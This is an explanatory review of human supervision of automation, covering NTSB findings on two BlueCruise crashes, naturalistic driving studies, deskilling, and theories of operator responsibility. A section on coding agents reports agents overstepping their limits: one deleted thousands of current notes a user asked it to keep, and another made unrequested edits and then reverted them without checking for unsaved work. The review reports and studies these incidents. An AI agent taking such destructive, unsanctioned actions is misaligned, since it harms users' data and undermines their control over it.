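The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 in which cars hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people in total. Unlike Uber's operator, a paid employee testing an experimental car, both drivers were private motorists in cars that anyone could buy. They were driving 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise, a partial driving automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways while a camera checks that they are watching the road.

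| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and limit | 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone | 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone |
| Time for which the stopped car was in clear view | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds, or less if a car ahead blocked the view |
| Last alerts to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Driver's gaze in the last 5 seconds | Mostly on the central screen | Forward, probably at a phone |
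| How the monitoring system classed the driver | Attentive, with medium to high confidence | Attentive, with high confidence |
| Braking or steering to avoid the crash, by driver or car | None | None |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

In San Antonio, the driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, glancing only briefly at the road in between. His final glance lasted 0.2 seconds. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told police. A driver ahead of him had come upon the same stopped Honda and changed lanes in time.

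In Philadelphia, one driver's car had broken down and another driver had stopped behind it to help. A third driver swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford then arrived at high speed. Its sensors registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, but with a confidence of zero on a scale from zero to five, and emergency braking required a five. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds. Nobody knows whether the driver received the warning, but it would have come too late to help.

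Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars and cause false alarms. Emergency braking is a separate system, but Ford said that it would not expect current versions to recognise a stationary car reliably at such speeds at night. The cars' failure to brake was therefore not a malfunction in the ordinary sense. The owner's manual included warnings about various limitations but did not specifically mention the 65 mph rule. A driver who had often felt the car slow down behind other traffic could easily have expected it to stop for the Honda.

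### Overreliance, and a driver who had been drinking

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It cited the system's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the middle lane as contributing factors. The Honda driver's blood alcohol was nearly four times the legal standard for presuming impairment, which may be why he had stopped there.

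The finding of overreliance is fairly convincing in this case. Police saw no signs that the Ford driver was intoxicated, and he had owned the car since it was new and driven it almost 12,000 miles. The two alerts show that he had twice looked away for at least five seconds without a break. People also look at navigation screens when they drive manually, but looking away for that long is difficult for someone who has to steer. The investigators also believed that he understood the system's limits, which is less clear given what the manual left out.

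The Philadelphia driver was 23 and had been drinking. Investigators estimated from a hospital test taken three and a half hours after the crash that her blood alcohol when she crashed was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the legal limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis, though nobody could establish when. The probable cause was her impairment, distraction that was probably due to her phone, and overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's failure to make its speed-limiting system work with BlueCruise.

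Alcohol makes it hard to tell how much the automation mattered. About 30 percent of US road deaths occur in crashes that involve an alcohol-impaired driver, and most of those drivers presumably had no hands-free system to rely on. The investigators inferred the driver's overreliance from the earlier alert and from the way she seemed to hold her phone above the steering wheel, where the camera would class her as looking at the road. But they could not interview her, examine the phone or find out how well she knew the system. At least some of her inattention and speeding also began before the hands-free system took over. The car's data show that almost two minutes before the crash, she was already doing 77 mph with her eyes off the road. BlueCruise was available but not engaged then, although adaptive cruise control may have been on.

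BlueCruise could still have made things worse by holding the car steadily in its lane. A drunk driver who had to steer might have drifted, noticed and slowed down, or might have crashed sooner. The San Antonio crash is much better evidence that a sober driver can come to rely too much on such a system.

### The camera and the regulator

Both drivers satisfied the monitoring system in the last five seconds before their crashes, for different reasons. The system alerted a driver only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could therefore watch the road less than 4 percent of the time and never receive an alert. In Philadelphia, the camera could detect which way the driver was facing but not that a phone was in the way.

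The NTSB concluded that the system did not effectively prevent distraction and recommended that Ford make it detect short glances away that add up over time, and distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held between the driver and the road. These changes would address both crashes.

It also found that Ford let drivers use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off and set cruising speeds up to 20 mph above the limit, even with the speed-assistance system on. It recommended that Ford require emergency braking to be on and allow less speeding. BlueCruise could also operate in work zones with reduced speed limits, and in Philadelphia the car's map still had the old limit of 55 mph.

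The investigators also criticized federal oversight. The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring and does not require carmakers to record whether partial automation was on before a crash. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the investigators asked the transport department and the road safety regulator, NHTSA, to set requirements for such data. Neither had done so by 2026, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider such requirements. The European Union requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems before a crash.

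NHTSA requires manufacturers to report serious crashes in which partial automation was in use, but a manufacturer can only report a crash it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the investigators called. By December 2025, Ford had reported 35 incidents and Tesla 2,439. Much of that gap may exist because Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, so the totals cannot show whose system is safer.

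From September 2029, a federal standard will require emergency braking in most new cars to activate for a stationary vehicle at up to about 90 mph, including at night. Below 62 mph the car must avoid the collision, but above that speed the standard does not specify how much the car must slow down.

Much of the analysis of the two BlueCruise crashes concerns the monitoring system and the lack of federal rules, but neither appears among the official causes. In Tempe, by contrast, the NTSB had listed Arizona's weak oversight as a contributing factor. Someone who reads only the statements of cause would get a narrower picture of the BlueCruise crashes than the investigators had, and would attribute more of the responsibility to the drivers.

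### Knowing how the story ends

Accident reports encourage hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an event was easier to foresee than it was, once one knows that it happened. The Tempe timeline counts down to an impact that the operator did not know was coming, so every glance at her phone seems to lead to the death. Her longest glance of the trip led to no accident. It lasted 26.5 seconds without a break, on the same stretch of road, during the first lap of the route about 23 minutes earlier.

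Bruce Landsberg, the US agency's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the Tempe findings that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". It was predictable in the sense that a company that relies on people to watch a mostly reliable machine can expect that one of them will eventually be looking away when it fails. But nobody could have predicted that it would be this operator on this evening, so the crash's predictability is a better criticism of the company than of her.

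Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by relying on evidence from before the accident. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and operators said that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The company knew about this hazard, but its software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross there. That criticism would have been valid before the crash. The BlueCruise investigators similarly considered what drivers would have expected on a nearly empty motorway at night. They cited a laboratory study in which people shown very brief glimpses of road scenes missed 57 percent of sudden hazards when only 1 percent of the scenes contained one.

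The available data also affect which explanations investigators can support. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored what the forward sensors detected recorded nothing about the crash, while another module recorded the driver's gaze five times a second. The investigators could describe his inattention in far more detail than the car's failure to detect the Honda. This difference may make his part in the crash seem larger, though it does not make the finding about him wrong.

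A more basic problem is that investigators start with a bad outcome, so they rarely see the failures that people caught. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If operators were watching a phone on 1 percent of those runs, there was one fatal crash in 500 runs with a phone and none in 49,500 without, which would suggest that phones were very dangerous. If they were watching a phone on half the runs, there was one fatal crash in 25,000 runs with a phone and none in 25,000 without, which would show almost nothing. The true share is unknown. Uber found 18 operators who had broken its phone rule in the year before the crash, but it seldom checked.

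The reconstruction of the Tempe crash supports the finding that the phone mattered there, but a single crash cannot show how often supervisors fail. The same applies to Air France 447, since other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely. The Tempe operator had also handled a handover correctly about 19 minutes before the crash, taking control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging.

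## Records of automation in everyday use

Records of everyday use, such as observers' notes from airliner cockpits or video of ordinary commutes, let researchers study the flights and drives that accident reports leave out. They show people doing their usual tasks, with ordinary distractions and no staged failures. However, because nobody assigns the automation at random, people who use it a lot may differ from those who do not, and users may switch it on at easier moments.

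### Watching ordinary flights

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a panel of regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and researchers that advised the US aviation regulator, reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 reports that pilots and others had voluntarily sent to a US database. It also obtained summaries of 9,155 ordinary flights on which trained observers had noted problems and how the crew dealt with them.

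Equipment malfunctions were a factor in 15 percent of the accidents, but observers also recorded malfunctions on 20 percent of normal flights. The definitions differ, since investigators count malfunctions that contributed to an accident, while observers count any that might complicate a flight. Even so, crews clearly deal with malfunctions regularly. Only one flight in ten went as the crew had planned it and entered it in the flight management system. Accident reports contain very little about how crews handle malfunctions and changes of plan, which supports Hollnagel and Dekker's complaint that researchers overlook how people adapt.

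Over 60 percent of the accidents involved an error in manual flying. Investigators described the pilots as out of the loop in more than half of the accidents, and as overconfident in the automation in about a quarter. The group chose accidents that involved the systems it was studying, so these shares do not apply to air accidents in general.

Mode errors also occurred on ordinary flights. When observers rated a crew's use of automation during climb or descent as poor or marginal, the use of modes was a factor in more than 40 percent of cases. Calling out and cross-checking mode changes, as procedures required, did not fully protect crews from confusion. The crews who avoided confusion anticipated what the aircraft would do next and discussed it in more depth than required. In terms of situation awareness, they were good at projection as well as perception.

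Observers also found that crews commonly skipped some required checks on data entered into the flight management system. This usually did no harm because the stored routes were nearly always right. The group compared the checks to seat belts, which people miss only after a crash. The pattern fits the attentional account of complacency and shows that complacency can occur among professionals with a written procedure to follow.

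### Airlines and the ladder of levels

Several airlines at first had policies that arranged cockpit automation in a simple hierarchy of levels. After using these policies for a while, they told the Flight Deck Automation Working Group that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the flight management system on or off separately, so an aircraft with only the autopilot on is neither more nor less automated than one with only the automatic thrust on. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

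Under some policies, confused pilots were supposed to switch off all the automation and fly by hand until they had worked out what was happening. The group thought this might be too simple, because in some aircraft it could be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the automatic thrust on.

Jamieson and Skraaning cite the airlines' experience as evidence against levels of automation. They also cite a 2014 workshop where a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful for designing automated oil-drilling systems, and nobody said yes. The airlines' experience is better evidence because they had tried the idea in daily work and given it up. It shows that a single ladder of levels is a poor way to instruct pilots, but it does not test the routine-failure trade-off, which could still hold between two systems that clearly differ in how much they do.

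### What drivers do over a month

For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent Volvo S90 cars to 29 people near Boston for four weeks each and asked them to drive as they normally would. The cars had Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to hold the wheel. Analysts coded the video for when drivers were using a phone, pressing buttons, eating, grooming or handling objects.

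Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by version. The table gives the percentage of motorway driving time that each group spent on these activities.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Total hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 | 2.6 |
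| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 | 25.9 |

Groups A and B began cautiously, then more than tripled the share of time they spent on other things with Pilot Assist on. This fits the idea that people relax as a system proves reliable. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

When the percentages are weighted by hours driven over the whole month, only group C was clearly more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, at 32 percent of its driving time against 17. Group A was distracted for about 11 percent of its time with Pilot Assist and 14 percent by hand, and group B for about 11 and 12 percent. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a summary from the US insurers' road safety institute that led the study, therefore overstates the result when it says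 that all three groups did distracting things more often with Pilot Assist.

The rise in group B is also based on very little driving. Its members used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in the second fortnight, so the figure of 24.7 percent represents about nine minutes, nearly all of it spent on things like eating and grooming. Group C did more than four-fifths of all the driving with Pilot Assist, but it differed from the other groups in several ways, any of which might explain its behaviour. It had the newest software, the researchers had recruited its members for high motorway mileage, and their training emphasised the system's benefits more than its limits.

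Even a large and consistent difference would leave the direction of cause uncertain, because a driver who wants to eat a sandwich may switch the automation on for that purpose. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* reports that people used partial automation more than 70 percent of the time over six to eight weeks, but less when the driving was demanding. Comparing automated with manual driving therefore partly means comparing easy roads with hard ones. A larger project, AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation*, draws on data from more than 230 drivers and is designed to examine whether drivers turn the system on when they plan to do something else or are getting drowsy.

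Ebel, Berger and Lingenfelder found that drivers' average glance at the touchscreen was 12 percent longer when the car automated one part of the driving task, and 20 percent longer when it controlled both speed and steering. Automation affected drivers' glances and use of the screen more than speed or bends in the road did. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025), which uses data from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles, also reports that drivers took longer glances inside the car when it kept itself in the lane, and shorter ones as speed increased. They were still adjusting to the risk, but they seem to have counted the automation as part of their safety margin.

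### Learning how long one can look away

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) shows drivers adapting to the system that monitors them. The study followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, the car monitored attention only by sensing force on the steering wheel. If a driver applied none for a while, the car showed a silent visual reminder, then played sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

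According to IIHS, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in a little over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. In around half of these cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but were not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Most drivers nudged the wheel within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 ended in a lockout, 12 of them with the same driver.

Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders became 26 percent more frequent per mile, while escalations fell by 64 percent. Video showed that, around the reminders, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. A manufacturer that counted only escalations would have missed this and might have concluded that its customers were becoming more careful. Mueller and colleagues concluded that the drivers had learned how long they could behave this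 way before the car reacted. The drivers in the two BlueCruise crashes also satisfied a monitoring system without watching the road properly.

This evidence is more convincing than the comparison between Volvo groups because the same people changed over time. But the researchers analysed behaviour only from ten seconds before each warning sequence to ten seconds after it. Drivers might have been more attentive during the long stretches without a warning, or might have learned to pass the sensor's checks without paying attention.

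### Takeovers that nobody requested

In most takeover experiments, the car asks the driver to take control and a researcher times the response. On real roads, drivers often have to decide for themselves when to take over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers whose cars ran or recorded with openpilot, a driver-assistance program. After excluding turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, they had 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car.

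In 65.6 percent of cases where drivers braked or steered, they started before the automation disengaged, though typically by less than a tenth of a second. These drivers were responding to something they had noticed rather than to the car handing back control.

The danger often grew briefly after drivers took over. Wang and Zhou measured it by time to collision, which is the gap to the car in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives three seconds. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5 percent of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before.

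This does not mean that the drivers responded badly. Time to collision keeps falling until the driver brakes hard enough to reverse it, which happens when

relative deceleration > (closing speed)² / gap

In the example, the driver must brake hard enough to decelerate relative to the car ahead at more than 10² / 30, or about 3.3 metres per second squared. This is fairly hard braking and takes a moment to build up. In the cases that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation disengaged. A carmaker that judged a takeover safe as soon as the driver touched the pedal would miss this period.

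Nobody knows what would have happened if these drivers had left the automation on. It might have braked a moment later, or not at all. The cameras faced only the road, so there is no way to tell from the data whether a driver who took over late had been looking at a phone. Every clip contains a takeover, so the collection leaves out drivers who should have taken over but never did.

### Finding fewer polyps without AI

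Bainbridge's claim that unused skills fade is hard to test with everyday records. Almost every group that the Flight Deck Automation Working Group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual flying skills, but few had direct evidence because airlines usually do not collect data on it. Hospitals, by contrast, record how often a doctor finds something.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. Doctors then used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

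Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent afterwards (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The obvious interpretation is that using AI made the doctors worse at working without it, but there are several others. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found a clear difference, but patients can also differ in their symptoms and in why they were referred. The doctors may also have been more tired or hurried, because the number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

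The results with AI switched on strengthen these doubts. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. Trials have generally found that AI increases detection. If only the doctors' unaided skill had declined, one would expect the AI to make up for most of the loss. The low rate suggests that the patients or working conditions may also have changed, although doctors who had come to search less carefully could have done worse even with the AI on.

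Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something practised thousands of times, and Casner's airline pilots kept their handling skills for much longer. The doctors may have grown used to a marker on the screen and kept waiting for one after the system was gone. That habit might disappear after a few weeks without AI, while a lost skill would need retraining. Researchers could tell which had happened by testing the same doctors on recorded examinations before they started using AI, after several months with it, and again after a break.

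### When AI agents act on a user's computer

People who supervise AI agents often cannot watch every action. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) studied public complaints about Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI, three coding agents that edit files and run commands on a user's behalf. Yan reconstructed 30 incidents in which an agent did something the user had not expected it to be able or allowed to do, or in which a control did not work as the user expected.

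| When the user noticed | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Before the action began | 0 |
| During the action | 9 |
| After the action, but before further effects | 5 |
| After damage had occurred | 16 |

In one case, a user asked an agent to leave recent files alone and to show a list of old ones before deleting them. The agent deleted thousands of current notes, and there was no backup. Another commenter pointed out that the request had no punctuation and could be misread. Yan classed this as one of five incidents in which a person relied on a written instruction as if the software enforced it.

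In 17 incidents, a control existed and worked as designed, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the system enforced it. Only three incidents involved a control that failed even though the user had understood it correctly. In another five, users did not know that the agent or tool could do what it did. These failures resemble mode errors more than complacency, since an attentive person could make the same mistake if the screen did not show which rules applied. More reliable controls would not have helped much in most of the 30 cases. Yan recommends that agents show what each permission covers.

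When users stepped in, they fully contained the problem in six incidents, partly contained it in eight, and failed in another eight. In the rest, they did not try or the outcome is unknown. One user typed "STOP" when an agent began making edits nobody had asked for. The agent stopped editing, but then tried to undo its changes without checking whether the user had unsaved work. Users sometimes could not tell what the agent had already done, whereas an operator who takes over a power plant at least knows that the plant is now in manual control.

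The incidents do not show how often any of this happens. Yan looked for well-documented failures among 1,161 candidate reports, made decisions on 106 records, and left most of the others unread. The zero in the table is also less striking than it looks, because an incident normally qualified only if the agent had done something with real consequences, which would have excluded most cases where a user spotted a bad plan and cancelled it. Yan also did all the coding alone, without a check on its consistency. The study is useful for identifying ways supervision can fail, though new kinds of failure were still turning up when Yan stopped reading.

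*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, reports rates from usage logs of its agent Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.

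People therefore seem to move from approving each step to letting the agent run and intervening when something looks wrong. That may be sensible, because someone who has to approve hundreds of harmless steps may stop reading them. The higher rate of interruptions could mean that experienced users watch more closely, give the agent harder tasks, or have to interrupt more because they no longer refuse individual steps. The logs don't show which explanation is right, because they record the interruptions people made and not the ones they should have made. They also don't distinguish a user who watched carefully and saw nothing wrong from one who wasn't watching.

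## Theories of how much responsibility an operator bears

When a coding agent deletes files after a user leaves it running unattended, the user has done almost none of the work. Many people who supervise automation are in a similar position, and it is not obvious how responsible they are for the outcome. Engineers and philosophers disagree about this partly because they mean different things by responsibility. Some try to calculate the operator's causal responsibility, while others ask when it is fair to blame the operator, or anyone at all.

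### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a formula for causal responsibility. It measures the share of the uncertainty about the resulting action that would remain for someone who knew everything the automation had done. In their model, this remaining uncertainty can only come from the person, so they count that share as the person's responsibility.

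They measure uncertainty as entropy, which is roughly how much one learns, on average, by finding out what happened. A result that was certain beforehand has an entropy of zero. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has less than half a bit, because one can usually guess the result. For outcomes with probabilities p, the entropy H is −Σ p log₂ p, and the person's share is

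Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action that finally results. The Ys stand for the information the automation collected, its analysis and the action it selected, and the vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". If an alarm gives one of two recommendations (Y) and the operator makes the final choice (X), the formula becomes

Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

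Suppose an alarm recommends action half the time, and the operator departs from its advice in 10 percent of cases of each kind. The operator then also acts half the time, so H(X) is one bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the choice nine times in ten, which leaves

H(X | Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

The operator's share is 0.469 bits out of 1, or about 47 percent. The second version of the formula gives the same answer. The four combinations of advice and choice have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, so their joint entropy is 1.469 bits, and subtracting the alarm's one bit leaves 0.469.

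Someone who follows the alarm nine times in ten still has a 47 percent share of the responsibility, because entropy rises steeply with the first few departures from the alarm.

| How often the operator departs from the alarm | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 1% of cases | 8% |
| 10% of cases | 47% |
| 50% of cases | 100% |
| Always | 0% |

The last two rows show how narrow the measure is. It assigns full responsibility to an operator who ignores the alarm and tosses a coin, but none to one who always does the opposite of what the alarm recommends, because the alarm still predicts all of that operator's choices.

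The score can also understate what a person did. If the alarm is wrong in 10 percent of cases of each kind, and an expert who never looks at it is always right, her decisions differ from its advice in exactly those cases. Her share is then 47 percent, even though switching the alarm off would change nothing. The formula can be defended, because Douer and Meyer define the share as the person's unique contribution, and the alarm alone would have got the other 90 percent right. This makes the score more useful to an engineer who wants to know what a person adds to a system than to an investigator who wants to know who caused an outcome.

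Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. They assumed that the operator is rational and knows how accurate the weapon is. In their numerical example, the operator's share of the responsibility fell below 20 percent when the weapon was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as good. When the two were equally good, the operator's share was 40 to 60 percent if both were accurate and 60 to 80 percent if both were poor.

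If the operator and the designers disagree strongly about how bad each possible error is, for example because one side considers hitting a civilian far worse than the other does, the operator has reason to overrule even a superior machine. In one such case, the operator's share of responsibility rose from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

The model gives the same score to an operator who must approve each attack and to one who can only stop an attack already under way. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between these arrangements may matter less than people think, and that requiring a human in the loop can be futile. But the model does not account for time, and the takeover studies suggest that whether a person can intervene often depends on how much time they have. The model also assumes that people behave consistently, so it does not apply while an operator is still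 learning or getting tired.

### A dairy where the best operator scores zero

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to a real workplace. Operators in the control room of an Israeli dairy look after 30 milk tanks. When a sensor signals that a tank is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, one of the sensors short-circuits and signals that a tank is empty when it still contains milk. If the operator then presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

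Together, the tanks set off about 3,900 alarms a month, and about 99.975 percent of alarms are right. Operators thought that remembering when they had last filled a tank let them tell, about 90 percent of the time, whether it was empty. An unnecessary flush costs 5,040 shekels on average. Climbing up to look inside the tank takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alarm was right.

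Even when an operator thinks that a tank still has milk in it, the alarm is so reliable that there is a 99.775 percent probability that the tank is empty. The expected cost of pressing the button is 0.00225 × 5,040, or about 11 shekels, while the expected cost of checking is 0.99775 × 750, or about 748 shekels. The best policy is to comply every time, and an operator who does so has a causal responsibility of zero. Small changes in the costs would not affect this conclusion, since a ruined tank would have to cost about 330,000 shekels before checking made sense.

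Douer and colleagues then described three incidents to five people who worked at the dairy. In one, an operator obeyed a false alarm and ruined milk worth 10,000 shekels. The control-room operator thought the person in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, quality manager, finance chief and production worker assigned that person high responsibility. In another incident, the operator doubted an alarm, went to check and found that it was right. Three of the five held the operator responsible for the resulting loss, so some employees blamed the operator both for obeying an alarm and for doubting one.

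The researchers acknowledge that five people's ratings are only an anecdote. Douer and Meyer (2019) tested actors and observers more systematically in a laboratory study, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*.

The supervisor in the story had filled the tank half an hour before the milk was ruined, and complained that the operator could have called to ask. But the operator had no way of knowing that this alarm was the one to ask about. If a one-minute call costs a fifteenth as much as a 15-minute check, calling before every flush would cost about 194,000 shekels a month to prevent a single loss of about 5,000.

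A better alarm might have solved the problem more cheaply. A full tank normally lasts about four hours, so software that compared each alarm with the time of the last refill could have flagged this one as suspicious. The score of zero is for an operator with the information this job provided, and it does not measure whether the job's designers should have provided more.

### Does complying count as a contribution?

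One objection to the zero is that the milk would have survived if the operator had not pressed the button. A measure by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern supports this objection. It sets a person's responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of other things that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on the person's action. In the dairy, the outcome already depended on the button press, so N is zero and the operator's responsibility is 1, the maximum.

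Douer and Meyer considered this measure but rejected it for system design because it applies to a known set of actions, while designers need an average over future cases. The two numbers are compatible because one covers a single occasion, on which the operator's action was decisive, and the other covers many occasions, over which the operator added nothing to what the alarm had already determined.

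An inquiry into a particular accident needs a different kind of measure. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers two measures for a single past event. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable the decision was.

In their example, a system reports a signal that the operator ought to accept, but the operator's own evidence points strongly the other way. The system's report alone would make a real signal 72 percent likely, and the operator's evidence alone would make it 1 percent likely. Together they make it 8 percent likely. The operator rejects the signal, which turns out to be real. Douer and Meyer compare the combined estimate with the two separate ones and calculate that the operator supplied about 79 percent of the information. They also rate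 the decision as fully reasonable despite its bad outcome, because rejecting had the higher expected value.

The measure of reasonableness has a technical weakness, because its scores depend on the unit of cost. The best option always scores 1, and any other option scores e^(−d), where d is how much worse its expected value is. For a dairy operator who suspects a false alarm, checking is about 737 shekels worse than complying. The decision to check scores practically zero if costs are in shekels, but about 0.48 if they are in thousands of shekels. The measure can identify the best decision, but it can't be used to judge how unreasonable the others were until someone justifies a scale.

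There is also a philosophical case for counting compliance toward an operator's responsibility. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) describe a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person cannot blame the coin, because they chose to rely on it. Similarly, an operator who adopts a policy of always obeying an alarm has made a decision, and others can fairly ask whether it was a good one.

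Two operators can have the same ResQu score for different reasons. The dairy operator complied because checking would have cost far more than it saved. Some of Skitka's students followed a monitoring aid even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be perfect. A student who did everything the aid indicated, and nothing else, would also have a causal responsibility of zero. A low score can reflect either sensible reliance or carelessness, so it should not excuse an operator by itself.

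### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) focuses more on how much blame an operator receives than on how much the operator contributed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" to describe a human operator who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. The operator thereby protects the technology's reputation for reliability.

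Elish's main historical example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water in part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct display of the reactor's water level, so they inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

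Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission later described problems throughout the system and recommended better control rooms, but it also said that human failures had turned a minor incident into a major accident. Managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

The operators switched off the pumps, and Elish accepts that their actions made the accident worse. Because they overrode the automation, their causal responsibility was considerable by almost any measure. A moral crumple zone therefore cannot simply be a person with a small causal share. The operators lacked accurate information, and so lacked the ability to choose well.

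Elish argues that rules can push blame towards the operator before anything has gone wrong, so the idea involves more than finding a scapegoat. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of an aircraft. Under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When a crash results from the interaction between pilot and autopilot, as with Air France 447, only the pilot can be at fault under these rules because the autopilot has met its standard.

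People do not always blame the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians' only sign of the malfunction was that patients reported pain. The accidents also became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones are more likely to form just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate. The suggestion is plausible, but it is based on a handful of well-known cases. Surveys such as *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* are a better way to measure how readily people blame an operator.

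The term is also easy to apply too widely, since almost every operator works within a system that other people designed. A useful test is to imagine how a careful person would have done in the same seat. The displays at Three Mile Island could easily have misled a careful operator, whereas an attentive driver in Tempe would probably have stopped in time. The Uber operator was therefore a moral crumple zone to the extent that people blamed her for the company's decisions, such as removing the second operator, but blaming her for watching a phone was not misplaced in the same way.

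### Can a harm belong to nobody?

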